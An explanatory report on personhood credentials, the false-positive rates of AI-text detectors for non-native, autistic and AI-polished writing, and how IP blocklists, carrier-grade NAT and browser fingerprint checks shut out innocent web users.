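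Proponents reply that people could choose among several issuers. Someone without a passport might enrol through people who know them, and someone who distrusts the state might prefer a private issuer. Porcelli would avoid a new enrolment by using the digital identity wallets that every European Union member state must offer free of charge. The wallet would show the person's official identity to one issuer, which would return a limited number of blinded tokens for use elsewhere.

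The EU wallet would help many Europeans, but a person with valid papers could still fail because of their phone. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, the wallet's Android app enforces Play Integrity, and users complained in February 2025 that this shut out GrapheneOS, LineageOS and older phones.

### Lending and selling

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. Porcelli notes that Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time, ended up with members renting their keys to "puppeteers". *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that per-person limits hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

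According to *zk-X509* (2026), cryptography can't stop people from lending their credentials, because a willing holder can always use one on someone else's behalf. Keeping the key in hardware makes it harder to copy, but again requires users to have a particular device. Legal liability may deter lenders when a government issues the credential, though presumably only if somebody can identify them, which the privacy protections are meant to prevent.

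The proponents' best reply is to limit how many accounts each credential can verify. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts, since a single lender could then supply a whole bot network. With a limit of one account each, an abuser who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 lenders. If each charged $5, the accounts would cost $50,000. In 2010, paying people to solve 10,000 puzzles could cost as little as $10, at the lowest price Porcelli cites. The higher cost would make most spam unprofitable, but not a fraud that earns hundreds of dollars per account. The limit would also leave lenders, who may well be poor, with bans they can't escape.

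### Power over who counts as a person

Someone has to decide who gets a credential. Porcelli cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that a system without a logically central authority can't rule out one party posing as many. An issuer that wrongly refuses someone shuts them out of every site that depends on it, just as a shared filtering vendor would by wrongly blocking them.

Having several issuers reduces this problem, but if a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can open five accounts. Adler and colleagues think this tradeoff is worthwhile, because a small, fixed limit still prevents mass deception and people can turn to another issuer.

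It is less clear that several issuers would survive. Cloudflare notes that sites cannot report back on the quality of an issuer's tokens, which makes it hard for a new issuer to earn trust. Age checks are a discouraging precedent. In the American states that require them, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify ages, according to a study Porcelli cites.

Cloudflare also warns that a system built to show that someone solved a puzzle could later be used to require an Apple or Google account, or a device from a particular maker. It proposes judging any new method by whether people anywhere could build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if attestation from specific manufacturers becomes the only workable signal. Google's QR check can meet Cloudflare's standard only while the puzzles remain available.

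## How often AI-text detectors accuse human writers

A personhood credential can show that a real person submitted an essay, but not that they wrote it. Schools and publishers that care who wrote a text still have to judge the text itself, and many use detectors to help. Published estimates of how often detectors flag human writing as AI-generated range from 0% to 100%. The choice of detector explains much of that range, and the kind of writing explains some of the rest. People who write a text themselves and then have AI polish it are a separate case, because a detector can correctly pick up the AI's edits but wrongly attribute the whole text to AI.

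### How detectors work

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families: those that use word statistics, those that compare language-model probabilities, and trained classifiers.

The simplest detection method uses word statistics. A language model estimates how probable each word in the text was, given the words before it. The more predictable the words, the more likely the detector is to flag the text as machine-written.

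Perplexity puts this into one number. For a text of *N* words, where P(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to word *i* after the words before it,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(*w*ᵢ) ]

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8. If the writer swaps the last word for a rarer one with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity doubles to about 5.7.

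A learner with a small vocabulary usually uses the common word, which the model also rates as likely, so perplexity stays low. Mistakes raise perplexity because the model gives misspelt words and wrong endings a low probability, as it does rare words. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) confirmed this by looking at the probabilities of individual words. A learner's essay can therefore be more or less predictable than a native speaker's, depending on which effect is stronger.

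Perplexity also varies by genre, which makes a single cut-off risky. Al Ali and colleagues measured the entropy, or logarithm of perplexity, of Czech texts. A collection of human writing, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.3, and AI text that imitated it averaged 2.1. A cut-off of 2.7 would separate the two well, but it would also flag as AI-written most of the thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, which averaged only 2.3.

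Detectors that compare probabilities try to correct for this. Binoculars runs two language models on the same text and takes the ratio of their results, so that a predictable subject affects both halves of the ratio. Fast-DetectGPT compares the writer's wording with alternatives that a language model might have produced. AI text tends to be more probable than these alternatives, while the difference is smaller for human text.

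Developers build a trained classifier by collecting large numbers of human and AI texts, labelling them, and training a program to tell the two apart. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. According to Epoch AI, Pangram's makers say they push its false-positive rate towards zero with hard-negative mining, which means searching for human texts that the classifier gets wrong and training it on those. GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is (its "perplexity") and how much that predictability varies within the text (its "burstiness").

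A classifier can also rely on irrelevant features of a text. One that Al Ali and colleagues built for Czech wrongly flagged 28% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. These essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look identical to ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false-positive rate rose to 58%. The classifier apparently treated rare characters as a sign of human writing, although its training data contained no non-breaking spaces.

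### The 2023 test on TOEFL essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the belief that detectors are biased against non-native writers. In March 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors, including early versions of GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The published paper gives average false-positive rates of 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones.

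Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 were flagged by all seven. If the detectors had erred independently, each at its own rate, all seven would have flagged no more than about three. Some essays evidently set off almost every detector, so a teacher who checked one flag with a second detector would have learned less than it seemed. The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest.

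Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT "enhance the word choices" in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. Perplexity rose in the first experiment and fell in the second, as the theory predicts.

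The first result is more damaging to the detectors, because they flagged the essays less often after AI had edited them. The second is weaker evidence of false accusations. ChatGPT had written part of each simplified American essay, so flagging one was not clearly wrong.

The gap between 61% and 5% is too large to be due to chance, even with fewer than 100 essays in each set. But the two groups differed in more than their first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and their writers were preparing for a test that rewards a clear, standard structure. The American essays came from children answering different questions. The detectors might also have flagged an adult native speaker trained to write for the TOEFL, and might not have flagged a Chinese 13-year-old. The TOEFL writers were probably nearly all Chinese, so their essays don't represent non-native writers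 in general.

A better-matched comparison in the same paper used abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text, even after adjustment for reviewers' ratings. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), and the comparison measured predictability rather than how often detectors flagged the abstracts.

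Text length may also matter. According to Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Turnitin reported in October 2023 that its detector flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Turnitin was testing its own product, but the claim fits the general finding that detectors do worse on short texts.

The 2023 results are a chapter of Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), but they describe detectors as they were in March 2023. Al Ali and colleagues later ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector that had given them free access. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a clear improvement on 2023, when the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays,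 but the rate may still worry students. Perplexity no longer explained the errors, since Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with it. Some other feature of the TOEFL essays triggered the flags, and nobody has identified it.

### Learners of Czech

In their main experiment, Al Ali and colleagues tested whether the bias also appears in Czech. They compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. They also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

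The learners' essays were less predictable than those of the native-speaking children. Their average entropy was 3.48, against 3.19 for the children's essays, or perplexities of about 32 and 24. The same model gave the opposite result for the English essays from 2023, with perplexities of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. Czech words change their endings far more than English words do, so learners have many more chances to make the mistakes that raise perplexity.

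The researchers then tried three detectors: a simple classifier based on which words a text contains, a neural one called RobeCzech, and Plagramme. The RobeCzech figures below come from a version trained with random characters added, to stop it relying on unusual spaces. These are the false-positive rates:

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Proficient learners | Native speakers aged 16–18 |
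|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| RobeCzech | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

No detector was consistently more likely to flag language learners' writing. The two detectors the researchers built performed badly for all writers, and the kind of text mattered more than the writer's first language. The word-based classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, while Plagramme flagged 4%.

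This is good evidence that detection need not be biased against learners. It is weaker evidence that Plagramme treats learners of Czech fairly, because the researchers could run only 100 essays from each of the larger groups through it, and two wrong flags against one are too few to rule out a moderate difference. We can also infer little about English from this result, since Plagramme did much worse on the TOEFL essays.

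### Manuscripts before and after editing

Two groups of writers may always differ in something besides language. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English, each with a native-speaking editor's revision. The documents came from Wordvice, a company that sells such editing and employs one of the paper's three authors. About half were academic work, and most of the rest were application essays and similar texts.

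They ran both versions through 13 freely available detectors. The table shows false-positive rates for six of them on documents from 2018 to 2022, when AI could have written very little:

| Detector | Family | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Word statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |
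| RoBERTa | Classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

A second set of results in the paper gives somewhat different figures for the same years, such as 21.9% and 8.9% for MAGE, but the pattern is much the same.

The rates near 100% probably reveal more about the cut-off than about the detectors. To compare the 13 on equal terms, Park and colleagues converted each one's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, which uses the average logarithm of the word probabilities, the formula was

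score = 1 / (1 + exp[−2 × (log-likelihood + 5)])

The score passes 0.5 when the log-likelihood is above −5, or a perplexity below about 148. The manuscripts' average score of 0.98 corresponds to a perplexity of around 20. Ordinary prose is so far below the perplexity cut-off that the detector was bound to flag nearly everyone. A school that set the threshold using known human writing, as a policy cap requires, would get a very different rate.

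Binoculars' near-perfect result needs similar caution. The study included no AI-written text, so a detector that never flagged anything would also have scored 0%.

Comparing the two versions of each document is more informative, because the author and subject stayed the same. Editing by a native speaker cut MAGE's false-positive rate by more than half, so something about the non-native drafts was raising their writers' risk of being falsely flagged. But the same editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate by about six percentage points, perhaps because corrected text is more predictable. These effects generally grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 among the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most heavily edited fifth.

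A non-native writer who pays for editing may therefore lower their risk with one detector and raise it with another, usually without knowing which one a journal or university will use. The amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in how any detector's scores changed, so the effect on a particular document remains mostly unpredictable. Because the study included no manuscripts by native speakers, it can't show how much higher the risk for non-native writers was before editing.

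### Autistic writers

Some autistic people believe detectors and readers mistake their style for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and thought being autistic was the reason, and a student who called her own writing "formulaic".

Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

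Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and shorter posts were flagged more often. The researchers therefore repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, all cut to 300 words. The gap widened slightly, with 1.7% of posts from the autism forums flagged, against 1.2% of the comparison posts. After adjusting for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the researchers found that posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged, or about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

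The researchers could not check who was autistic. Some people in the autism forums were not autistic, and some in the general forums were, which would tend to hide part of a real difference. But the posts run up to 2024, so AI may have written some of them. If people in the autism forums used AI more often, perhaps for help with wording, the true gap would be smaller than it looks. Perplexity was roughly the same in both groups, so low perplexity doesn't seem to explain the gap.

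OpenAI's detector dates from 2019, and nothing suggests that current detectors share its errors. The RoBERTa detector that flagged 93% of the Wordvice manuscripts appears to be a version of the same software. The gap between 2% of Reddit posts and 93% of academic manuscripts could partly reflect how different the texts are, but it is so large that the two teams may also have set up the detector or read its output differently. An operator shouldn't assume that either rate would apply to its own users.

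The evidence for other groups is even thinner. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Those accusations could have come from software, teachers' suspicions or both.

### The best current detectors

The strongest commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes on ordinary human prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on web pages from before 2022. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages as AI-written, or about 0.01%. A free model from the same company flagged 1,593, or about 8%.

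The difference between those two shows why a detector shouldn't be judged by its brand. The free model's errors also varied by type of site, with fewer than Binoculars on government and university pages but more on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues could still use the free model because they were estimating the share of AI text across the whole web and could correct the total for known errors. A teacher judging one essay can't make that correction.

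The most direct answer to the TOEFL study comes from the admissions essays described earlier, where GPTZero flagged almost nobody who applied before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues looked for a higher false-positive rate among applicants who had submitted scores from TOEFL or IELTS, another English test, and found no evidence of one. Across all six years, 1,580 applicants had such scores, and each wrote several essays of 250 to 500 words, so the sample is much larger than the 91 essays in the 2023 TOEFL study. The essays were also written for real admissions decisions, where a false accusation would matter.

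GPTZero gave the researchers free access but had little opportunity to influence the result, since the essays came from a university's own files. A greater limitation is that the researchers counted only flags that GPTZero reported with high confidence, so an instructor who also acts on less confident results will accuse more people. The applicants were graduates who had time to revise their essays and, presumably, fairly good English, so their results may not apply to a 15-year-old who has just moved to an English-speaking country.

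Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on human and AI writing. The human sample contained 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known writers. A third came from blogs, a third from fiction and a third from scientific papers, and all predated 2022.

Epoch AI generated the AI sample with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. For each of the 99 writers, it showed each model five of the writer's passages and asked for a new one in the same style. It then asked the model to write on the same topic from a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", with no author to imitate. This produced 297 passages of each kind.

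| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI passages from a short prompt missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Style-imitating scientific passages missed (of 99) | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the human passages while still catching nearly all the plainly prompted AI text. Jabarian and Imas had also found very low false-positive rates for Pangram. Originality.ai's overall false-positive rate was 4%, but it wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages (about 10%) and only three of the 330 others. A magazine that used it to screen short stories would wrongly accuse far more people than the overall rate suggests.

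All three detectors did worse when AI imitated a particular writer, especially in science. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Some of the misses were verdicts of "mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero can return and which Epoch AI counted as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate for imitated text to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. The test used each detector's default setting. A stricter setting might catch more imitations, but it would probably also flag some human writing as AI.

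Zero errors in 495 passages can't rule out a small risk, but the choice of writers matters more. Epoch AI wanted people with a substantial body of published work, so its sample has no school pupils or ordinary students. It also has no separate group of non-native writers, although some of the scientists may well be non-native. Nobody was writing under a time limit or giving a 100-word answer. Established authors tend to have a distinctive voice, and many have editors, so they are probably among the people detectors are least likely to mistake for a machine. Their published work may even have been among the human examples used to train the detectors, which would make the detectors look more accurate than they are.

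The sample also stops before 2022, so it can't show whether detectors flag people who have since picked up habits from chatbots.

Good current detectors seem to pose little risk to adult non-native English speakers who write carefully and without AI. The bias that Liang and colleagues found in 2023 no longer accurately describes GPTZero, at least at its high-confidence setting. But a weaker commercial detector still flagged almost a quarter of the TOEFL essays, and many free detectors are worse. The reassuring studies apply to a university only if it uses the same products at similar settings. The evidence is weakest for young learners and for short pieces written in class, which is perhaps where schools are most tempted to use a detector.

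### Human writing that AI has polished

Many people now write a text themselves and have a chatbot correct the English. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested how detectors classify such texts, using 72 abstracts of journal articles from 2021 or earlier. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half by authors in countries where few people speak English as a first language.

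GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but two free tools, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 17% and 32%. Neither free tool showed a clear bias, since ZeroGPT flagged slightly more of the native group and DetectGPT slightly more of the other. In each group, 44% of the abstracts were wrongly flagged by at least one of the three tools, so an editor who used all three and trusted any flag would have accused almost half of these authors.

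Pratama then had ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each improve the clarity of every abstract, which gave 144 polished versions. GPTZero, the most accurate of the three detectors on the originals, labelled 18 of the non-native group's 72 polished abstracts (25%) as 100% AI, compared with 8 of the native group's 72 (11%).

Those numbers suggest a bias but don't establish one. The 144 cases are not all independent, because each abstract appears twice, once for each chatbot. The choice of chatbot also made a bigger difference than the author's background. GPTZero gave the 100% label to 28% of the abstracts polished by Gemini and 8% of those polished by ChatGPT. A chatbot may also rewrite more of a text when the English needs more work. GPTZero would then be responding to a real difference in how many of the words came from AI, although a score of 100% would still be wrong about who did the research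 and wrote the first draft.

Detectors reacted even more strongly to short letters in a dermatology journal after ChatGPT had polished them. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) compared letters by American authors with letters by authors from three Asian countries where English isn't the main language. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human, but marked 75% to 85% of the polished versions as AI-generated. They marked only 15% to 25% with high confidence, so an editor who ignored weaker flags would have accused far fewer people, though still many.

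Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) defend their own study in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, saying that the rates were similar whatever the writers' language background. Du and Koga object that working at an American institution doesn't make someone a native speaker. The same objection applies to Pratama's groups. If some of the "native" writers grew up speaking another language, both studies would tend to understate any real difference.

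In 2023, having ChatGPT improve a TOEFL essay made it much less likely to be flagged, because detectors treated plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI. Detectors have since become better at recognising a chatbot's own style, which polishing with ChatGPT adds to text that would otherwise have passed. A non-native writer who follows the early advice to run an essay through ChatGPT now increases their risk of being flagged.

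A more accurate detector may not help authors whose journals allow such polishing, since even Pangram flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts in the test described earlier. Those flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, but the journals want to know whether AI wrote the text in the author's place.

When AI polishing is allowed, even an unbiased detector can flag a much larger share of non-native writers, because they have more reason to use it. Suppose a journal allows polishing, and 60% of its non-native authors and 20% of its native authors use it (these shares are invented). If a detector flags 75% of polished manuscripts and 0.1% of the rest, whoever wrote them, it will flag about 45% of the honest non-native authors and 15% of the honest native ones. Testing the detector only on unaided writing would give a false-positive rate of 0.1% for both groups.

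## Who is blocked by address lists and browser checks

A website trying to stop scrapers or fake accounts usually has to judge visitors before they write anything, based on their internet address and how their browser responds. Thousands of unrelated people can share one address, so address lists tend to hurt people whose provider can't give them their own. Browser checks tend to hurt people with unusual software or privacy tools, such as those that block advertisers' tracking, because these can make a browser look suspicious.

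### One address, one user

An address usually gets onto a blocklist because somebody saw spam or an attack come from it. Goodell notes that Spamhaus, which publishes such lists, also includes addresses that have "a bad reputation associated with them". A rate limit needs no list, because the server slows or refuses any address that sends too many requests.

Both methods assume that one address belongs to one person or household. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has a device that sends spam. A household with clean devices and its own address gives no reason to be blocked, but if it shares the address with 499 other customers, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them has such a device (1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁹). If so, blocking the address would typically block one or two customers whose devices send spam and almost 500 innocent ones.

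In 2015 Ofcom, the British telecommunications regulator, warned that blocking one shared IP address as a source of spam could affect an internet provider's "entire subscriber base".

### Why so many people share an address

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Organisations in North America and Europe had received the largest blocks decades earlier, which left far fewer addresses for countries that came online later.

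Internet providers use carrier-grade NAT to serve more customers with the public addresses they have. A home router lets a family's phones and laptops share one public address by tracking which device each reply should go to. Carrier-grade NAT does the same inside the provider's network, so hundreds or thousands of customers can share an address.

In *One IP address, many users*, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed compared each country's number of internet users with its number of IP addresses. Large parts of Africa and South Asia had the most users per address, while Australia, Canada, Europe and the United States had the fewest. People in developing regions depend heavily on mobile networks, which often use carrier-grade NAT. A shortage of addresses doesn't fully explain the use of carrier-grade NAT, because many networks with more addresses than users have adopted it too.

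People who use a VPN generally know it and can turn it off. Customers behind carrier-grade NAT didn't choose it and usually don't know about it, so they are unlikely to work out why a website has blocked them.

### Cloudflare's study of shared addresses

In a study Cloudflare published in October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed examined whether these customers get worse treatment. Nothing in a web request shows that it came through carrier-grade NAT, so they first had to collect known examples. They used over 9,000 measurement devices around the world to trace the route from a home connection to its public address. If the route passed through an address reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the customer was probably behind such a system. They also searched the names providers give their addresses for hints such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPN services to see which addresses those used.

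The researchers identified more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, which many subscribers share, along with 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. They trained a classifier to distinguish the three groups, mainly by how varied the traffic was. Thousands of people sharing an address use many different browsers and visit unrelated websites, whereas a single scanning program may send as many requests that all look alike. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on address ranges it hadn't seen in training, but it may do worse on providers that leave none of the clues used to find the examples.

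Cloudflare scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot. It labelled 4.8% of requests from the median carrier-grade NAT address as bots, compared with 4.7% from the median other address. The mean was 7% for carrier-grade NAT addresses and 13.1% for the others, because some of the others sent only bot traffic. Most carrier-grade NAT addresses stayed below 15%. A shared address therefore tends to carry a little abuse and a lot of ordinary browsing.

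Websites applied rate limits to carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as to other addresses. Giotsas and Fayed found no bias in Cloudflare's bot scores and traced the gap to rules set by Cloudflare's customers. They say the likely reason is that many people share each address, so their legitimate requests together exceed what a rule allows for one address.

That explanation is plausible, but the study does not establish that the bot scores are fair. It compares how often Cloudflare labelled requests as bots, without an independent record of which requests came from bots. If bots make up a smaller share of requests behind carrier-grade NAT, the false-positive rate there could be higher even though the median labelling rates are similar. Cloudflare also has an interest in finding that its customers' settings are at fault.

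The threefold gap probably understates the unfairness. When a limit restricts a single household's address, somebody in that household probably sent the excess requests, but when 200 households share the address, most of them did nothing unusual.

### How common massive sharing is

A team from Akamai and three universities developed a way to find shared addresses from traffic volume alone. One household's internet use is erratic, but the combined use of hundreds of households rises and falls smoothly each day. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, tested for this pattern in three steps:

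1. They counted the requests from an address in each hour of a Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which gave 72 numbers.
2. They used a Fourier transform to break these numbers into regular waves of different lengths. The strongest wave had to repeat every 24 hours.
3. They rebuilt the traffic from its average and the three strongest waves, and measured how well the result matched the real counts.

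The measure of fit was

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − rebuilt)² / Σ(actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means a perfect match. Three waves fit erratic traffic badly because it takes many waves to reproduce. An address counted as "massively shared" if its R² was above 0.7. To see how many households it takes to reach that threshold, the researchers added together traffic from addresses with one subscriber each. In one American network, the combined traffic consistently exceeded 0.7 once it included 75 of these addresses, and across networks in several countries it took between 45 and 160.

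In July 2025, the 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses that passed the test sent 41% of the IPv4 requests reaching a large content delivery network, a company whose servers deliver other companies' web pages. The 1.6% is less certain than the 41%, because the test also picked out up to about 2% of addresses that should have had only one subscriber, and such mistakes could make up much of the 1.6%. But ordinary households send too little traffic for these mistakes to explain the 41%.

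Hsu and colleagues summarise the variation between countries as 1% to 3% of active addresses carrying 25% to 54% of IPv4 traffic, but some countries are far outside that range. In Somalia, 62% of active addresses were massively shared and carried 97% of the traffic. The table covers only traffic from internet providers' networks, not cloud companies' networks.

| Region | Share of providers' IPv4 traffic from massively shared addresses | Part of that shared traffic from mobile networks |
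|---|---|---|
| Asia | 54% | 36% |
| Africa | 51% | 66% |
| South America | 50% | 20% |
| North America | 29% | 26% |
| Europe | 23% | 52% |
| Oceania | 20% | 10% |

Some countries depend on shared mobile connections more than regional averages suggest. In Nigeria, 83% of IPv4 traffic came from massively shared addresses, and mobile networks carried 92% of that.

Operators who respond to scraping by blocking their busiest addresses can block many innocent users. In 85% of countries, the busiest tenth of addresses sent over 90% of all traffic from massively shared addresses. Crawlers and other automated systems are also among the busiest, so operators can't tell from volume alone whether an address belongs to a scraper or is shared by many people. Massively shared addresses carried 36% of IPv4 traffic in January 2024 and 45% in October 2025.

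IPv6, the newer addressing system, has enough addresses for every household, and only about 6% of its traffic comes from massively shared addresses. A website that accepts IPv6 connections can therefore tell many of these households apart. This would help least in Africa, where less than 20% of the traffic from massively shared IPv4 addresses comes from customers who also have IPv6.

A website operator could also set a higher rate limit for addresses they know are shared, although a scraper could then hide among the other users, as in the earlier VPN example. A technical standard published in May 2026 gives network operators a way to report shared ranges, but Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear whether many will use it. Website operators would also need a way to check the reports, because a hosting company that sheltered scrapers could falsely claim that thousands of households shared each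 address.

### People who use Tor and VPNs

Websites have long treated anonymity services with suspicion. In 2015 Akamai reported an experiment in which Tor exit nodes, where Tor users' traffic joins the ordinary internet, were "much more likely to contain malicious requests". Akamai recommended heavily scrutinising Tor traffic or blocking it completely, using a product it sold. Goodell, who recounts this, adds that Cloudflare let its customers block addresses belonging to Tor and public VPNs.

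These examples are old, but the practice continues. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, writes that many systems block or challenge VPN and Tor traffic by default, and that some organisations ban Tor and data-centre addresses regardless of what the visitor does. Neither Goodell nor Castle measures how often websites block these users, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Operators reply that more abuse comes through these services, which is plausible because anyone running bots has a reason to hide their address. But Akamai compared requests rather than people, and a few scrapers can send a large share of an address's requests even when nearly all its users are innocent. An operator with an overloaded server has good reason to care about requests, but blocking the address would still shut out everyone else who uses it.

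Cloudflare found that the mean bot rate behind carrier-grade NAT was about half the rate elsewhere, which contradicts the operators' reply. Its figures do support blocking some addresses, because those that sent only bot traffic were outside carrier-grade NAT. Whether the reply holds for VPNs is unclear from the study. Its classifier identifies VPNs as a separate group, but the published comparison is only between carrier-grade NAT and everything else.

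A ban on data-centre addresses would also block people who never chose to use a proxy. Hsu and colleagues found that cloud companies' networks sent about 12% of the traffic from massively shared IPv4 addresses. Most of this came from addresses that showed several kinds of browser or app, which suggests people using a proxy rather than a single bot. Together these addresses sent roughly 4% of all IPv4 requests in the study. One of the proxy services the researchers examined is a security product for businesses, so some of its users are probably employees whose company routes all their browsing through it.

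Other rules block people whose IP address changes. Castle says operators commonly write rules such as blocking any session that uses more than two addresses in five minutes. Someone on a mobile network or using Apple's Private Relay can break that rule by accident.

### How privacy protection comes to look like tampering

A browser check runs a script in the visitor's browser that may collect the screen size, time zone, number of processor cores and graphics card. It may also have the browser draw a hidden picture and record exactly how it comes out. The combined results form a fingerprint.

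Bots often run on stripped-down browsers or disguise themselves, so the check looks for contradictions. Castle gives the example of a browser that identifies itself as Chrome 134 but lacks a graphics feature that version should have. If an ad blocker stops the check's script from running, the visitor looks like a simple bot that can't run scripts.

Some browsers hide details about a user's graphics hardware because websites can also use them for tracking. ritter.vg's *webgl renderer privacy* (2026) reports that Firefox users' graphics hardware produced 83,705 different descriptions, which Firefox groups into 131 before websites see them. Safari and Tor Browser give every website the same description, while Chrome gives the exact one.

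Castle compared ordinary Firefox with LibreWolf, a privacy-focused version of it, on the same computer. LibreWolf reported a different screen size and number of processor cores, and gave no details of the graphics card. It also reported Iceland's time zone, although the computer was in France. Each oddity might pass alone, but together they can lead a detection system to flag the browser as tampered with. LibreWolf does alter these values, but it does so to protect its users' privacy rather than to disguise abuse.

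If a detection system mislabels privacy-conscious visitors as bots, and its developers train the next version on those labels, the new version will learn to repeat the mistake.

### Pale Moon and other small browsers

A browser can fail these checks without hiding anything. In *Cloudflare blocks SourceForge* (February 2025), a user of Pale Moon, a small independent browser, complained that Cloudflare's check on the software site SourceForge never got past "Verifying". Hale reports in *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* that Falkon, SeaMonkey and an older supported version of Firefox also had trouble. BenFenner's Slashdot post, *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers*, lists similar episodes in March and July 2024, which Cloudflare had fixed within a week. The 2025 episode had lasted more than six weeks.

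Cloudflare's representative eventually posted an explanation on Pale Moon's forum. In *CloudFlare discussion thread*, mstremante (2025) named two functions that the browser lacked, one of which draws text in an image. Cloudflare was willing to stop checking Pale Moon for those two functions, but not for certain web security rules that Pale Moon handled differently from other browsers. The representative said that Cloudflare relied on well-known standards and did not single out the major browsers.

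Pale Moon's developers disputed this. They said that when testers changed the name of a browser that normally passed to Pale Moon's, Cloudflare blocked it. This shows that the name mattered, but it doesn't prove that Cloudflare was targeting Pale Moon, because these checks are meant to detect browsers whose behaviour doesn't match their stated name.

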